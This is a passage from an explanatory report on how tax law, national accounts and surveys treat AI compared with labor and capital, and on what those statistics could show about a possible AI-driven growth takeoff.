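| Software that staff abroad write | $3,333 | $700 | none |

For domestic spending, the income tax now treats labor, purchased services and assets the same. The national accounts distinguish AI that is an intermediate input from AI that is an asset, but a company deducts either in full in the first year. The main tax difference is payroll tax, which applies only when the company pays people.

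That difference can decide whether a company buys AI. The employee in the example costs the company $100,000 and keeps about $85,800 after payroll tax, so an AI system costing $95,000 is cheaper. Without the tax, the company could offer the same person $85,800 and would have no reason to buy the AI system. This assumes that wages stay the same. In practice, workers probably bear much of the payroll tax through lower pay, and some of the tax earns them a pension, so 15.3% overstates the push toward AI.

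The table also covers only the buyer. The AI provider pays payroll tax on its own staff. If $20,000 of the subscription goes to their pay and payroll tax, about $2,800 of that is payroll tax. The provider would also owe income tax on any profit, but Ramzanali notes that the leading AI companies are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Without profits to deduct from, they can only carry the loss forward to later years, so an immediate deduction is worth less to them than to a profitable company.

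### How an immediate deduction removes the tax on a return

Deducting an asset's full cost at once can cancel the corporate tax on an ordinary investment, even though it changes only the timing of the deduction and not the total. Suppose a server costs $100, brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless, for a pre-tax return of 10%.

- If the company deducts the $100 only when the server wears out, it pays 21% of its $10 profit, or $2.10. It ends up with $107.90, a return of 7.9%.
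- If it deducts the $100 at once, it saves $21 in tax, so the server really costs it $79. It later pays 21% of $110 and keeps $86.90, which is a 10% return on $79.

In the second case, the government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds. If the company also borrows the $79 at 10% interest, it can normally deduct the $7.90 of interest, which saves another $1.66 in tax. A server that earns only enough to repay the loan and interest would then leave the company $1.66 better off.

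The deduction is worth most to profitable companies that are building data centers. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though that figure isn't limited to depreciation.

### Rented AI and foreign rules

National accountants may treat a customer who uses a dedicated server under a long-term contract as the server's owner. US tax regulations, however, classify every cloud transaction as a service. The final rules in the Federal Register (2025) define a cloud transaction as one that gives a person on-demand network access to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources.

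In 2019 the Treasury proposed weighing several factors to decide whether a cloud transaction was a service or a lease. It later dropped the idea because it could not identify a cloud transaction that would properly count as a lease. The provider keeps possession and economic control of the servers and software, and can replace them with similar ones. Pay-per-use AI fits this description well, because a provider can run a customer's request on any of thousands of chips.

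A server on the customer's own premises may fall outside the definition, and general tax principles then decide whether it is leased. Separate rules cover downloads of programs and other content that copyright protects or once protected. It is unsettled whether that content includes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so the tax status of a downloaded model is less certain than that of the same model used over a network. When a product combines a program on the customer's laptop with a model in the cloud, the Treasury classifies it by the part that gives the customer the main benefit.

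The rules apply only to the international parts of the tax code, such as those that determine whether income counts as American or foreign. EY's *Treasury releases guidance package on classifying and sourcing digital content* (2025) reports that the Treasury has asked for comments on extending them. For a domestic customer, it matters less whether a payment is classified as rent or a service fee, because both are normally deductible immediately.

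The categories matter more in Germany. A German company deducts an AI subscription at once, as an American one does. It also deducts the cost of writing its own software at once, because section 5 of the Income Tax Act recognizes an intangible asset only if the company bought it. A self-built model is therefore never an asset for German tax purposes, though it is one in the national accounts. But the company has to spread the cost of a data center server over several years. A temporary rule for equipment bought between July 2025 and the end of 2027 allows a deduction of up to 30% of the remaining value each year. A company that buys a €100,000 server in January deducts roughly €30,000 in the first year, compared with €100,000 for a subscription at the same price. At a combined tax rate of about 30%, the buyer pays about €21,000 more tax that year, which it recovers later. German tax law therefore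 gives companies some reason to rent AI rather than own the hardware.

### Value-added tax

Most countries, though not the United States, also have a value-added tax (VAT). A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on purchases and sends the difference to the tax authority. Consumers can't reclaim the tax, so it falls on them.

Suppose a British retailer sells goods for £200 and adds £40 of VAT, at the standard rate of 20%. If it spends £100 on staff, it sends the whole £40 to the tax authority and has £100 left. If it spends £100 on AI instead, the provider adds £20 of VAT, which the retailer subtracts from the £40 it owes, so it still has £100 left. The authority still receives £40, half from the retailer and half from the AI provider. If the provider is abroad, the retailer, rather than the provider, reports the VAT on the service and normally reclaims it on the same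 return. VAT therefore gives the retailer no reason to prefer one over the other.

Most of what banks and private hospitals sell is exempt from VAT, so they can't reclaim the VAT they pay on related purchases. Suppose an AI service costs 90 before VAT and does work for which staff cost 100. A retailer can reclaim the VAT, so it would buy the service and save 10. A bank would pay 108 with VAT at 20%, so it would keep its staff.

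Payroll taxes offset part of this advantage. British employers pay National Insurance contributions of 15% on most of each salary, and the bank's staff cost of 100 includes them. The VAT exemption also gives the bank a reason to build AI with its own staff, whose pay carries no VAT, even if buying the service would be cheaper before tax. In the national accounts, building in-house would replace an intermediate input with own-account investment.

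US states and some cities have sales taxes instead, which businesses often can't reclaim. Chicago already taxes cloud computing (方, 2026, *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案*). It uses a tax on leases of personal property, so the same payment for rented computing can be a lease in Chicago and a service under the federal cloud rules.

### How heavily the United States has taxed labor and machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) combines all these taxes into effective rates on labor and capital. The labor rate is the share of an employer's cost that doesn't reach the worker as take-home pay or as benefits the worker values. The capital rate is the share of an asset's return, after depreciation, that companies and their investors pay in tax.

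"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates the effective tax on labor at about 25.5%, mostly payroll tax of 15.3% and income tax of about 10%. Including the benefits that people lose when they work raises the estimate to 33.5%. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax act. More generous depreciation rules explain about half of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s.

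They conclude that the optimal rates are close to the reverse, at 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital. In their model, a tax does more harm the more it reduces the supply of what is taxed. They assume that the supplies of labor and capital respond about equally to taxes, but that other problems in the labor market already keep employment too low, so labor should have the lower rate. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to those rates would raise employment by 4.0% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only 0.4% of consumption.

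Congress has changed the law several times since the period these estimates cover. Bonus depreciation shrank from 2023 to early 2025, and from 2022 to 2024 companies had to spread their deductions for domestic software development costs over five years. Both changes raised the tax on machines and software. The 2025 act reversed them, so the effective rate on equipment is probably back near the 5% that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for the period after 2017.

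The result depends heavily on how investors respond to tax. In many theoretical models, the supply of capital is extremely sensitive to its return, so taxing it does great harm. Acemoglu and colleagues use a much weaker response, an elasticity of 0.65, based partly on how people reacted to wealth taxes in places such as Denmark and Catalonia. They still find a bias against labor if the elasticity is 1. However, evidence from wealth taxes may not be a good guide to how quickly data center investment would move abroad.

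The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* makes a different objection. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some automation displaces workers while adding little to productivity. Using self-checkout machines as an example, the Tax Foundation points out that this argument leaves out the useful work employees can do once they no longer have to run a checkout.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an automation tax, which would apply to machines only in tasks where people have a comparative advantage. If Congress changed nothing else, the best rate they find is 10.15%, which would raise employment by 1.1%. Companies would automate a taxed task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. The tax might save jobs that machines do only slightly more cheaply, but it would not have saved the claims jobs in the earlier insurer example, where AI cost $0.40 per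 claim and an employee cost $10.

### Taxes on tokens, computing power and robots

Several members of Congress want to tax AI more directly. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill on AI-related unemployment (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would use taxes on technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Other proposals include an excise tax on data centers' energy use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

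Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, provide a way to compare such taxes by asking whether each one falls on final consumption or on capital used in production. At the time of publication, Korinek held an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

Their recommendations depend on how far AI has gone. In the first stage, AI has taken over much of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments should then rely mainly on consumption taxes, because wages are a shrinking base. A constant consumption tax raises money from the same sources as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth, each at this rate:

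equivalent rate = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

A 25% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. It also taxes people who live on their wealth, without discouraging new saving. But governments would have to keep the tax from falling too heavily on people who have lost their wages, which is why Korinek and Lockwood combine it with payments to everyone.

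At this stage, they would tax AI services that households buy but exempt business use. Suppose a business can do a job with AI for 10 or with staff for 12. A tax of 3 on AI raises its cost to 13, so the business chooses staff. The job then uses 2 more in resources, and the tax raises no revenue.

A tax on tokens would be fairly easy to collect because providers already meter them, and its revenue would grow as people used more AI. But a token is a poor measure of value. The AI Daily Brief summarizes objections from David Friedman, who points out that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis. Providers also divide text into tokens differently, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages.

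A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and 100% to one that costs $1. Its share of the cost would grow as prices fell. Korinek and Lockwood's version avoids these problems by charging a percentage of the price through the existing VAT. It would bring in less at first, since businesses buy most access to models, but countries with a VAT would still tax what those businesses sell to households.

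Kelly's bill shows how hard it can be to choose a unit. It puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data, according to Leahey (2026). But kilobytes measure the amount of data, and a large model may do hundreds of times as much computing as a small one on the same 10 kilobytes of text.

A tax on computing power could apply to chips or to their use. Large data centers are hard to hide, and few companies own them. But Korinek and Lockwood regard this as a tax on capital that would discourage investment, and in the first stage they would use it only if consumption taxes couldn't raise enough. The law would also have to distinguish AI from other work that can run on the same chips, such as weather forecasting. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* criticizes the case for such a tax for relying on overconfident predictions about decades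 of technological change.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most output and use much of it for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss the output that the systems use themselves, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing stock, where taking less now leaves more to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The tax code would have to identify AI systems as owners of capital, which current law doesn't do.

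Bill Gates has suggested that a robot that takes a person's job should be taxed as the worker was, which would replace some of the lost revenue. Korinek and Lockwood classify a robot tax as another tax on capital, but they acknowledge that it could also steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive. That may be worth some lost efficiency if compensating workers afterward is costly. They add that this approach stops working once human labor has lost most of its economic value.

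A robot tax also needs the most difficult definition. A law that counted machines would have to specify whether one program with 12 functions is one robot or 12. Statisticians would have the same problem counting AI workers. Acemoglu and colleagues' automation tax would need even more information, since officials would have to know which tasks people have a comparative advantage in.

| Tax | What the law would have to define |
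|---|---|
| Tokens, per unit | What a token is, for every provider, language and type of output |
| Computing power | Which chips or uses count as AI |
| Robots | What one robot is |
| Automation | Which tasks a machine has taken from people |
| VAT that covers all services | Nothing specific to AI |
| Tax on all capital income | Nothing specific to AI |

The last two rows strongly support general taxes, at least for raising revenue. According to 方's report, Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas of the Tax Policy Center take this view and suggest that stronger taxes on capital income may work better than a separate AI tax, since most gains from AI will probably be capital income.

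Korinek and Lockwood are more cautious about taxing capital income. They distinguish the normal return, which investors need in order to invest, from economic rent, which governments can tax without discouraging investment. A tax that allowed full expensing but no interest deductions would in theory fall only on rent. US law now allows full expensing for most equipment but still allows interest deductions, which is why the borrowed server in the earlier example came out ahead.

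### From tax returns to national accounts

Tax rules also affect the statistics, because in the United States the BEA bases its annual estimates of corporate profits largely on tax returns. But it can't use the reported profits without adjusting them. Suppose a company earns 100 a year before depreciation and buys a server for 100 that loses 25 in value each year. If it deducts the full price immediately, its taxable profit is zero in the first year and 100 in the second, although its business hasn't changed.

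The BEA therefore replaces tax depreciation with its own estimate of economic depreciation, the value that assets actually lose. In this example, that gives a profit of 75 in both years. The estimate affects profits and net domestic product but not GDP. If the server will last only two years, the true profit is 50 and the official figure is too high. The BEA depreciation rates that Acemoglu and colleagues used averaged 13.9% a year for equipment from 1981 to 2017, which is probably far too low for AI chips.

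Unadjusted tax data can suggest a boom and bust in software spending when spending has not changed. Suppose a company began writing software in the United States in 2022 and has spent 100 a year on it since. Under the five-year rule, it deducted 10 in 2022, 30 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, which left 210 still to deduct. The 2025 act let companies deduct such balances in full in 2025 or spread them over two years, according to the IRS. If the company deducted the whole balance in 2025, its software deductions rose from 50 in 2024 to 310 in 2025, then fell to 100 in 2026.

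Statisticians can correct for a known change in the law more easily than for companies relabeling their spending. From 2022 to 2024, a company that spent $100,000 on developing software saved $2,100 in tax in the first year, while one that spent the same on subscriptions or routine maintenance saved $21,000. This gave companies good reason to describe borderline work as maintenance. If they did the same in statistical surveys, recorded software investment would have been too low.

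The 2025 act removed most of this incentive for work done in the United States, but not for work done abroad. It may also have made records less informative, because a company that can deduct everything immediately has less reason to record whether a payment bought a service or an asset. Taxes on AI would create new reasons to relabel. If Congress taxed each AI agent as a worker, the insurer with 12 agents could merge them into a single claims program and cut its tax by more than 90% while still processing 6,000 claims a day.

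## What the choice means for forecasting takeoff

Some forecasters expect a takeoff, a rapid and self-reinforcing acceleration of AI capability or of AI-driven economic growth. The way statisticians classify AI affects which official figures would show a takeoff, and how soon, but it can't cause or prevent one. In growth theory, a takeoff depends on whether an economy can turn its output into more AI, and how well that AI substitutes for people.

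### Why growth could accelerate

An economy can turn part of its output into machines but not into workers. As machines accumulate, each new one has fewer people to work with and adds less than the one before. A common formula for this is:

output = *A* × capital^0.4 × labor^0.6

If capital doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by only 32%. Sustained growth therefore requires improvements in technology, *A*, as well as investment.

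Now suppose AI can do everything people do, so that economists can add the two together, as in Korinek's equation for the age of AGI:

output = *A* × capital^0.4 × (people + AI)^0.6

The economy can build both capital and AI. If people and AI each supply 100 units of work, doubling capital and AI raises output by 68%. If AI supplies 9,900 units and people still supply 100, it raises output by 99%. Once AI dominates, returns to the things that the economy can build have almost stopped diminishing, and growth depends on how fast it builds them:

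growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital and AI − depreciation

If an economy invests 20% of its output, each dollar of its capital and AI produces $0.50 a year, and 5% of that stock wears out each year, the economy grows 5% a year indefinitely without new technology. If better technology raises output per dollar to $1, growth rises to 15%. But if output per dollar stays at $0.50 and AI's short life raises depreciation from 5% to 15%, the economy shrinks by 5% a year until people invest more.

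The result is the same however statisticians classify AI. An intermediate input is like an asset that wears out completely within the period, and producers can still make more of it as output grows. Classifying AI as labor would mislead forecasters only if they then assumed that its supply grows as slowly as the population.

### Tasks that stay scarce

The calculation above assumes that AI can do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examine what happens if it can't. They assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so that the scarcest ones limit output. If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

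(1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *share* is the tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives gains of about 1% and 19%. If the elasticity were 1 or more, the gain would be infinite.

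The accounts affect this calculation through software's share of the economy. The 2% share is roughly what software publishers contribute to GDP, which leaves out software that banks and retailers write and own. In the earlier estimate of software's contribution to productivity, software's share of income across all industries was about 7%. With an elasticity of 0.5, using the 7% share raises the gain from 2% to 7.5%.

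Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, using a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

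GDP would be a poor guide to which future was coming. In the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for about 75 years as one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti derive a rough test for the case in which people's share of tasks dwindles toward zero. Growth eventually explodes if this figure is above 1:

(growth of people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

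The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If people's productivity grows by 0.5% a year and output by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a result just under 1, and a rate of 4% gives about 2. National accounts don't measure this rate under any classification of AI. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half their estimate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

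Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this question of scarce tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of those tasks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the model version the post discusses. The slower simulation probably underestimates AI's progress in cognitive work, which has been much faster than the historical average for machines. It is much less clear how soon machines can also do the physical tasks.

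### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of takeoff in economic statistics. An economic singularity, in his sense, is a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six tests:

1. Capital substitutes easily for labor, with an elasticity above 1.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
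4. Capital grows faster than output.
5. Information technology becomes a larger part of capital.
6. More productivity growth goes unrecorded in the accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now monitors his second, third and fifth tests along with other indicators. It leaves out the first because timely estimates are hard to produce, although that test is one of the most important in growth theory. It leaves out the fourth because the ratio of capital to output could eventually fall in a takeoff, as each machine produces more. It leaves out the sixth because regular data are lacking.

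| Reading on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

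The Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, and its two "strong" readings are weaker than they sound. The Lab compares each indicator with simulations that stay around that indicator's 2010 trend level, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators continue long upward trends. The second would also rise if statisticians capitalized more model building, even if developers did nothing differently.

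The supply-chain measures are useful because they don't depend on whether firms rent or own their AI. Suppose a bank with sales of 100 pays 50 in wages, keeps a surplus of 20 and pays 30 to an AI provider, which pays 6 in wages and keeps 24. Capital receives 29% of the bank's own value added. It receives 44% of the value added by the bank and the provider together, the same share as if the bank owned the AI and employed the provider's staff. A supply-chain share of 100% would mean that machines made a product and all its inputs. In electronics, where the Lab looks for machines that could reproduce themselves, the share is flat or slightly falling.

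Real interest rates don't depend on the classification either. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. But rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

### AI's income share and its user cost

Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators of how far AI has spread: the income that AI earns relative to labor, and its user cost. They link the two with this equation:

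log(AI income ÷ labor income) = constant + (σ − 1) × log(wage ÷ user cost of AI)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor, not between tasks. Cheaper AI raises AI's income relative to labor's only if σ is above 1. A forecaster needs both indicators because a falling income share could mean either that firms are abandoning AI or that its price is falling faster than their use of it is growing.

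The classification can distort the estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. Suppose the user cost of AI halves relative to wages. An industry pays 100 in wages and earns 20 from AI it owns, both before and after the change. Its fees for rented AI rise from 10 to 20. If the forecaster counts the fees, AI income rises from 30 to 40, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. If the forecaster leaves them out because they are intermediate inputs, AI income stays at 20 and the elasticity appears to be exactly 1. The forecaster would then miss that AI was taking a growing share of income.

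Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities from data on nine industries in 12 countries, for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019:

| Inputs compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All capital and labor | 0.54 |
| Computers, communications equipment and software, against all other inputs | 0.82 |
| Software, against all other inputs | 0.39 |

They then separate four inputs and use the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes. The estimates range from 0.38 to 0.89. When the price of computers and software changes, the elasticity between them and labor is 0.59, so cheaper computers and software have raised labor's share relative to theirs. This fits the view that scarce tasks limit automation.

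However, these estimates provide little evidence about a takeoff. They predate modern AI, and Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that AI could push the elasticities above 1 by taking over work that needs judgment. They also exclude the information and communications industry, where a takeoff would probably start.

Their simulation is also less reliable for distant years because it changes the cost share of computers and software by the same amount every year, however small that share has become. If the price of computers and software falls by 10% a year, their simulated share reaches zero within 30 years while labor's share rises. With a constant elasticity of 0.59 and wages rising by 1.8% a year, the share of computers and software relative to labor's would fall by about three-quarters over the same period and never reach zero.

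### A takeoff in three sets of accounts

Suppose a takeoff is under way in a country where 50% of income goes to AI, 30% to other capital and 20% to people. All the AI belongs to a domestic provider that has no other products and buys nothing from other firms. In one year, the quantity of AI grows by 40% and other capital by 10%, while the number of people and technology stay the same. Growth accounting then gives output growth of 0.50 × 40% + 0.30 × 10%, or 23%.

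| | AI as intermediate input | AI as capital | AI as labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Value-added growth in industries that use AI | 6% | 23% | 23% |
| Growth of labor input, weighted by pay | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Growth of GDP per unit of labor | 23% | 23% | −6% |
| TFP growth | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If agencies count AI as an intermediate input, the provider's value added grows by 40% and its customers' by only 6%. A forecaster could wrongly conclude that the boom was confined to one industry. If the provider were abroad, GDP would also grow by only 6%, because the provider's value added would count in the other country's GDP.

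If agencies count AI as capital, growth that comes from building more AI can continue without any rise in TFP. In the figures, this growth looks like an ordinary investment boom. A forecaster who also sees zero TFP growth might expect the boom to fade, as past booms did when returns diminished.

If agencies count AI as labor, output per unit of labor falls while GDP rises sharply. The statistics would look as if a wave of immigrants had arrived and made the average worker less productive. A forecaster could overlook that GDP per person had risen by 23%.

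In a takeoff, investment in chips, data centers and power supply would probably rise first under every classification, because providers have to build capacity before they can sell it. Customers' purchases of AI services would rise next, but most countries have no separate figure for these. Forecasters would watch the quantity of AI capital in each industry if AI were classed as capital, or human-equivalent hours if it were classed as labor. Output would rise later, because firms first have to reorganize, and measured productivity might dip in the meantime.

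### AI used by the company that built it

A takeoff could begin inside an AI company that uses its own models to develop better ones. Bontadini and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI makes the company's research more productive, which lowers the cost of new AI and encourages the company to build and use more of it. Other industries benefit more slowly because they first have to change how they work.

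An AI company doesn't sell the research it does for its own use, so that research has no market price. National accounts record it as own-account research, valued at cost. Suppose a company spends 40 a year on researchers and 60 on computing, and its AI then makes the research three times as productive. If the company still spends 100, recorded investment is still 100. If statisticians adjust that figure with a price index that follows the cost of researchers and chips, the recorded quantity of research stays flat too, even though the company now makes three years of progress at the old pace every year.

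GDP could even fall. Suppose households pay the company 15 for a chatbot service that uses computing costing the company 10, and the company then moves that computing to its own research. Consumption falls by 15 and research investment rises by 10, so GDP falls by 5 until households spend the money on something else. Similarly, if the company replaces half its researchers with AI that runs on its existing chips, recorded investment falls from 100 to 80.

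Reclassifying AI as an intermediate input wouldn't reveal the acceleration, because the company doesn't purchase the AI it makes and uses itself. Classifying it as capital wouldn't either, because the models already count as the company's assets, and statisticians value those at cost too. Counting human-equivalent hours would come closer. If 1,000 researchers worked with AI that did as much as another 2,000, the count would show most of the change, but only the company would have the data.

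The amounts are also small compared with the economy. In 2025, computing for US AI training cost roughly 0.4% of GDP. A doubling would add at most another 0.4%, and less after subtracting imported chips. The first external sign of faster research would more likely be a much better or cheaper model, though a company could delay that sign by keeping the model to itself. Bontadini and colleagues suggest that share prices may reflect investors' expectations earlier, but share prices also reflect expected profits and market power.

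### What "AI GDP" measures

Korinek and McKelvey designed "AI GDP" to make the AI industry visible as a whole. They imagine all data centers and AI laboratories on a separate island, which imports labor and electricity and exports AI services. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus those imports. In 2025, for the United States, it was:

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
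| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The island also imports its chips, but these count as both investment and imports, so the two entries cancel out. AI that a laboratory uses in its own research stays on the island and counts only through the cost of computing.

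AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025 before adjusting for price changes. The adjusted figure for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the entire US economy. That comparison means little, because it values 2025 output at 2023 prices, and few customers would buy so much AI at those prices. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI quality had passed into final output.

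AI GDP covers AI research better than GDP does, because it adjusts for the falling amount of computing needed to train a model of given quality. But the adjustment uses a constant rate of decline, which would stay the same if AI began to speed up research inside laboratories, until somebody estimated a new one. AI GDP is therefore more useful for measuring the size of the AI industry than for detecting a sudden acceleration.

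### Capability and computing power

Forecasters of takeoff mostly use direct measures of AI, such as computing power and capability, which don't depend on how statistical agencies classify it. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US computing power for AI grew from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, while output and productivity growth showed no similar break.

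Capability scores can also show a laboratory's internal progress as soon as someone tests its new model, before customers buy it. But a company can keep a model from outside testers, and computing power alone doesn't show whether the chips are doing research or serving customers. Neither capability scores nor computing power shows how much the work is worth. If scarce tasks hold the economy back, capability can take off long before GDP does, and a forecaster who assumes both happen at once will get at least one date wrong.

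Economic data can help show when those limits are weakening. While AI is cheap and people are still needed for many tasks, competition pushes its price down and income from AI may grow slowly. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for labor, because buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of older AI. AI prices might then fall more slowly or even rise. Falling prices are therefore a possible sign of takeoff at an earlier stage, while slower declines or rising prices could be a sign of it later. If prices stop falling while income from AI rises quickly relative to wages, AI is probably replacing people on a large scale, but if that income stagnates, progress has more likely slowed.

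## How governments could track AI's spread

Statistical agencies can classify AI differently for different purposes. They could keep the present rules in the core accounts, so that GDP stays comparable between countries, and publish supplementary tables that show the same AI as an asset, a purchased service and work done. Brookings recommends something similar, and would also track changes in labor and the time AI saves households.

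The insurer that pays $2,400 a day for AI to process claims would then appear in four places. Over 250 working days, the entries would be:

| Table | Entry for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Core accounts | Intermediate input of $600,000 |
| AI assets in use | $1 million of AI capital, owned by the provider |
| AI services bought | $600,000 |
| Work done by AI | 500,000 human-equivalent hours |

The asset figure assumes the same user cost as the earlier example, $0.60 a year per $1 of AI capital. All four entries describe the same AI, so adding them would make no sense. In the asset table, statisticians would also have to subtract the $1 million from the provider's industry to avoid counting it twice.

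If agencies publish several versions, a government that wanted to play down AI's effect on jobs could quote the spending and ignore the hours. The $600,000 is also an actual payment, while the $1 million and the 500,000 hours are estimates, so statisticians should probably label the asset and work tables as experimental.

### Building a satellite account

The natural place for such tables is a satellite account. Highfill and colleagues describe the three steps by which the BEA usually builds one:

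1. Find the product categories in the supply and use tables that include the subject.
2. Where a category also includes other things, estimate the share that belongs to the subject.
3. Use the tables to work out each industry's contribution to GDP, along with its output, employment and pay.

Suppose computer services worth 500 include AI services worth 60. If value added is half the industry's output, the simplest version of the calculation puts AI's contribution to GDP at 30. But AI providers may spend much more on computing than ordinary computer consultancies. If their value added is only a quarter of their revenue, roughly as in the earlier example of a provider with revenue of 17, the correct figure is 15.

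Estimating AI's share of each category is difficult. Highfill and colleagues found only partial data for each of the main areas:

| Area | Possible sources | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Trade statistics, chipmakers' annual reports, private market research | Trade categories mix AI chips with others, and annual reports may not separate US production |
| Software and computer services | Employment and wages by occupation | Data scientists and database architects also do other work |
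| Research | National Science Foundation surveys, federal budget documents | The surveys have not asked about AI consistently since 2019 |

A new account often takes years and usually needs money from Congress or another agency. In a December 2024 presentation, Highfill and colleagues asked the BEA's advisers how much priority AI should have over other research. Their proposed account would cover only the production of AI, so the BEA would still need the AI row described earlier to show which industries use it.

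### What surveys find now

The most current US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and 10% to 15% respond. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share rose to 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and to 25.0% in the one covering the two weeks to November 1.

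The wording of the question greatly affects these figures. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the share jumped from 10% to 17% when the bureau changed this to "any of its business functions". The new wording added about as much to the figure as the next 11 months of adoption did.

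In October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with the September executive order. The new question, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, states that SI used to be called AI and gives new examples, such as coding and customer service agents, in place of machine learning and voice recognition. The share of businesses using AI barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%, but the share that did not know whether they used it rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Because the bureau changed the name and the examples together, their effects would be hard to separate.

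The result also depends on whom statisticians count. Suppose nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 91% of the workers. Estimates for the United States around the end of 2025 differ partly for this reason:

| Who counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
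| Firms with any AI-related technology, weighted by employment | 78% |

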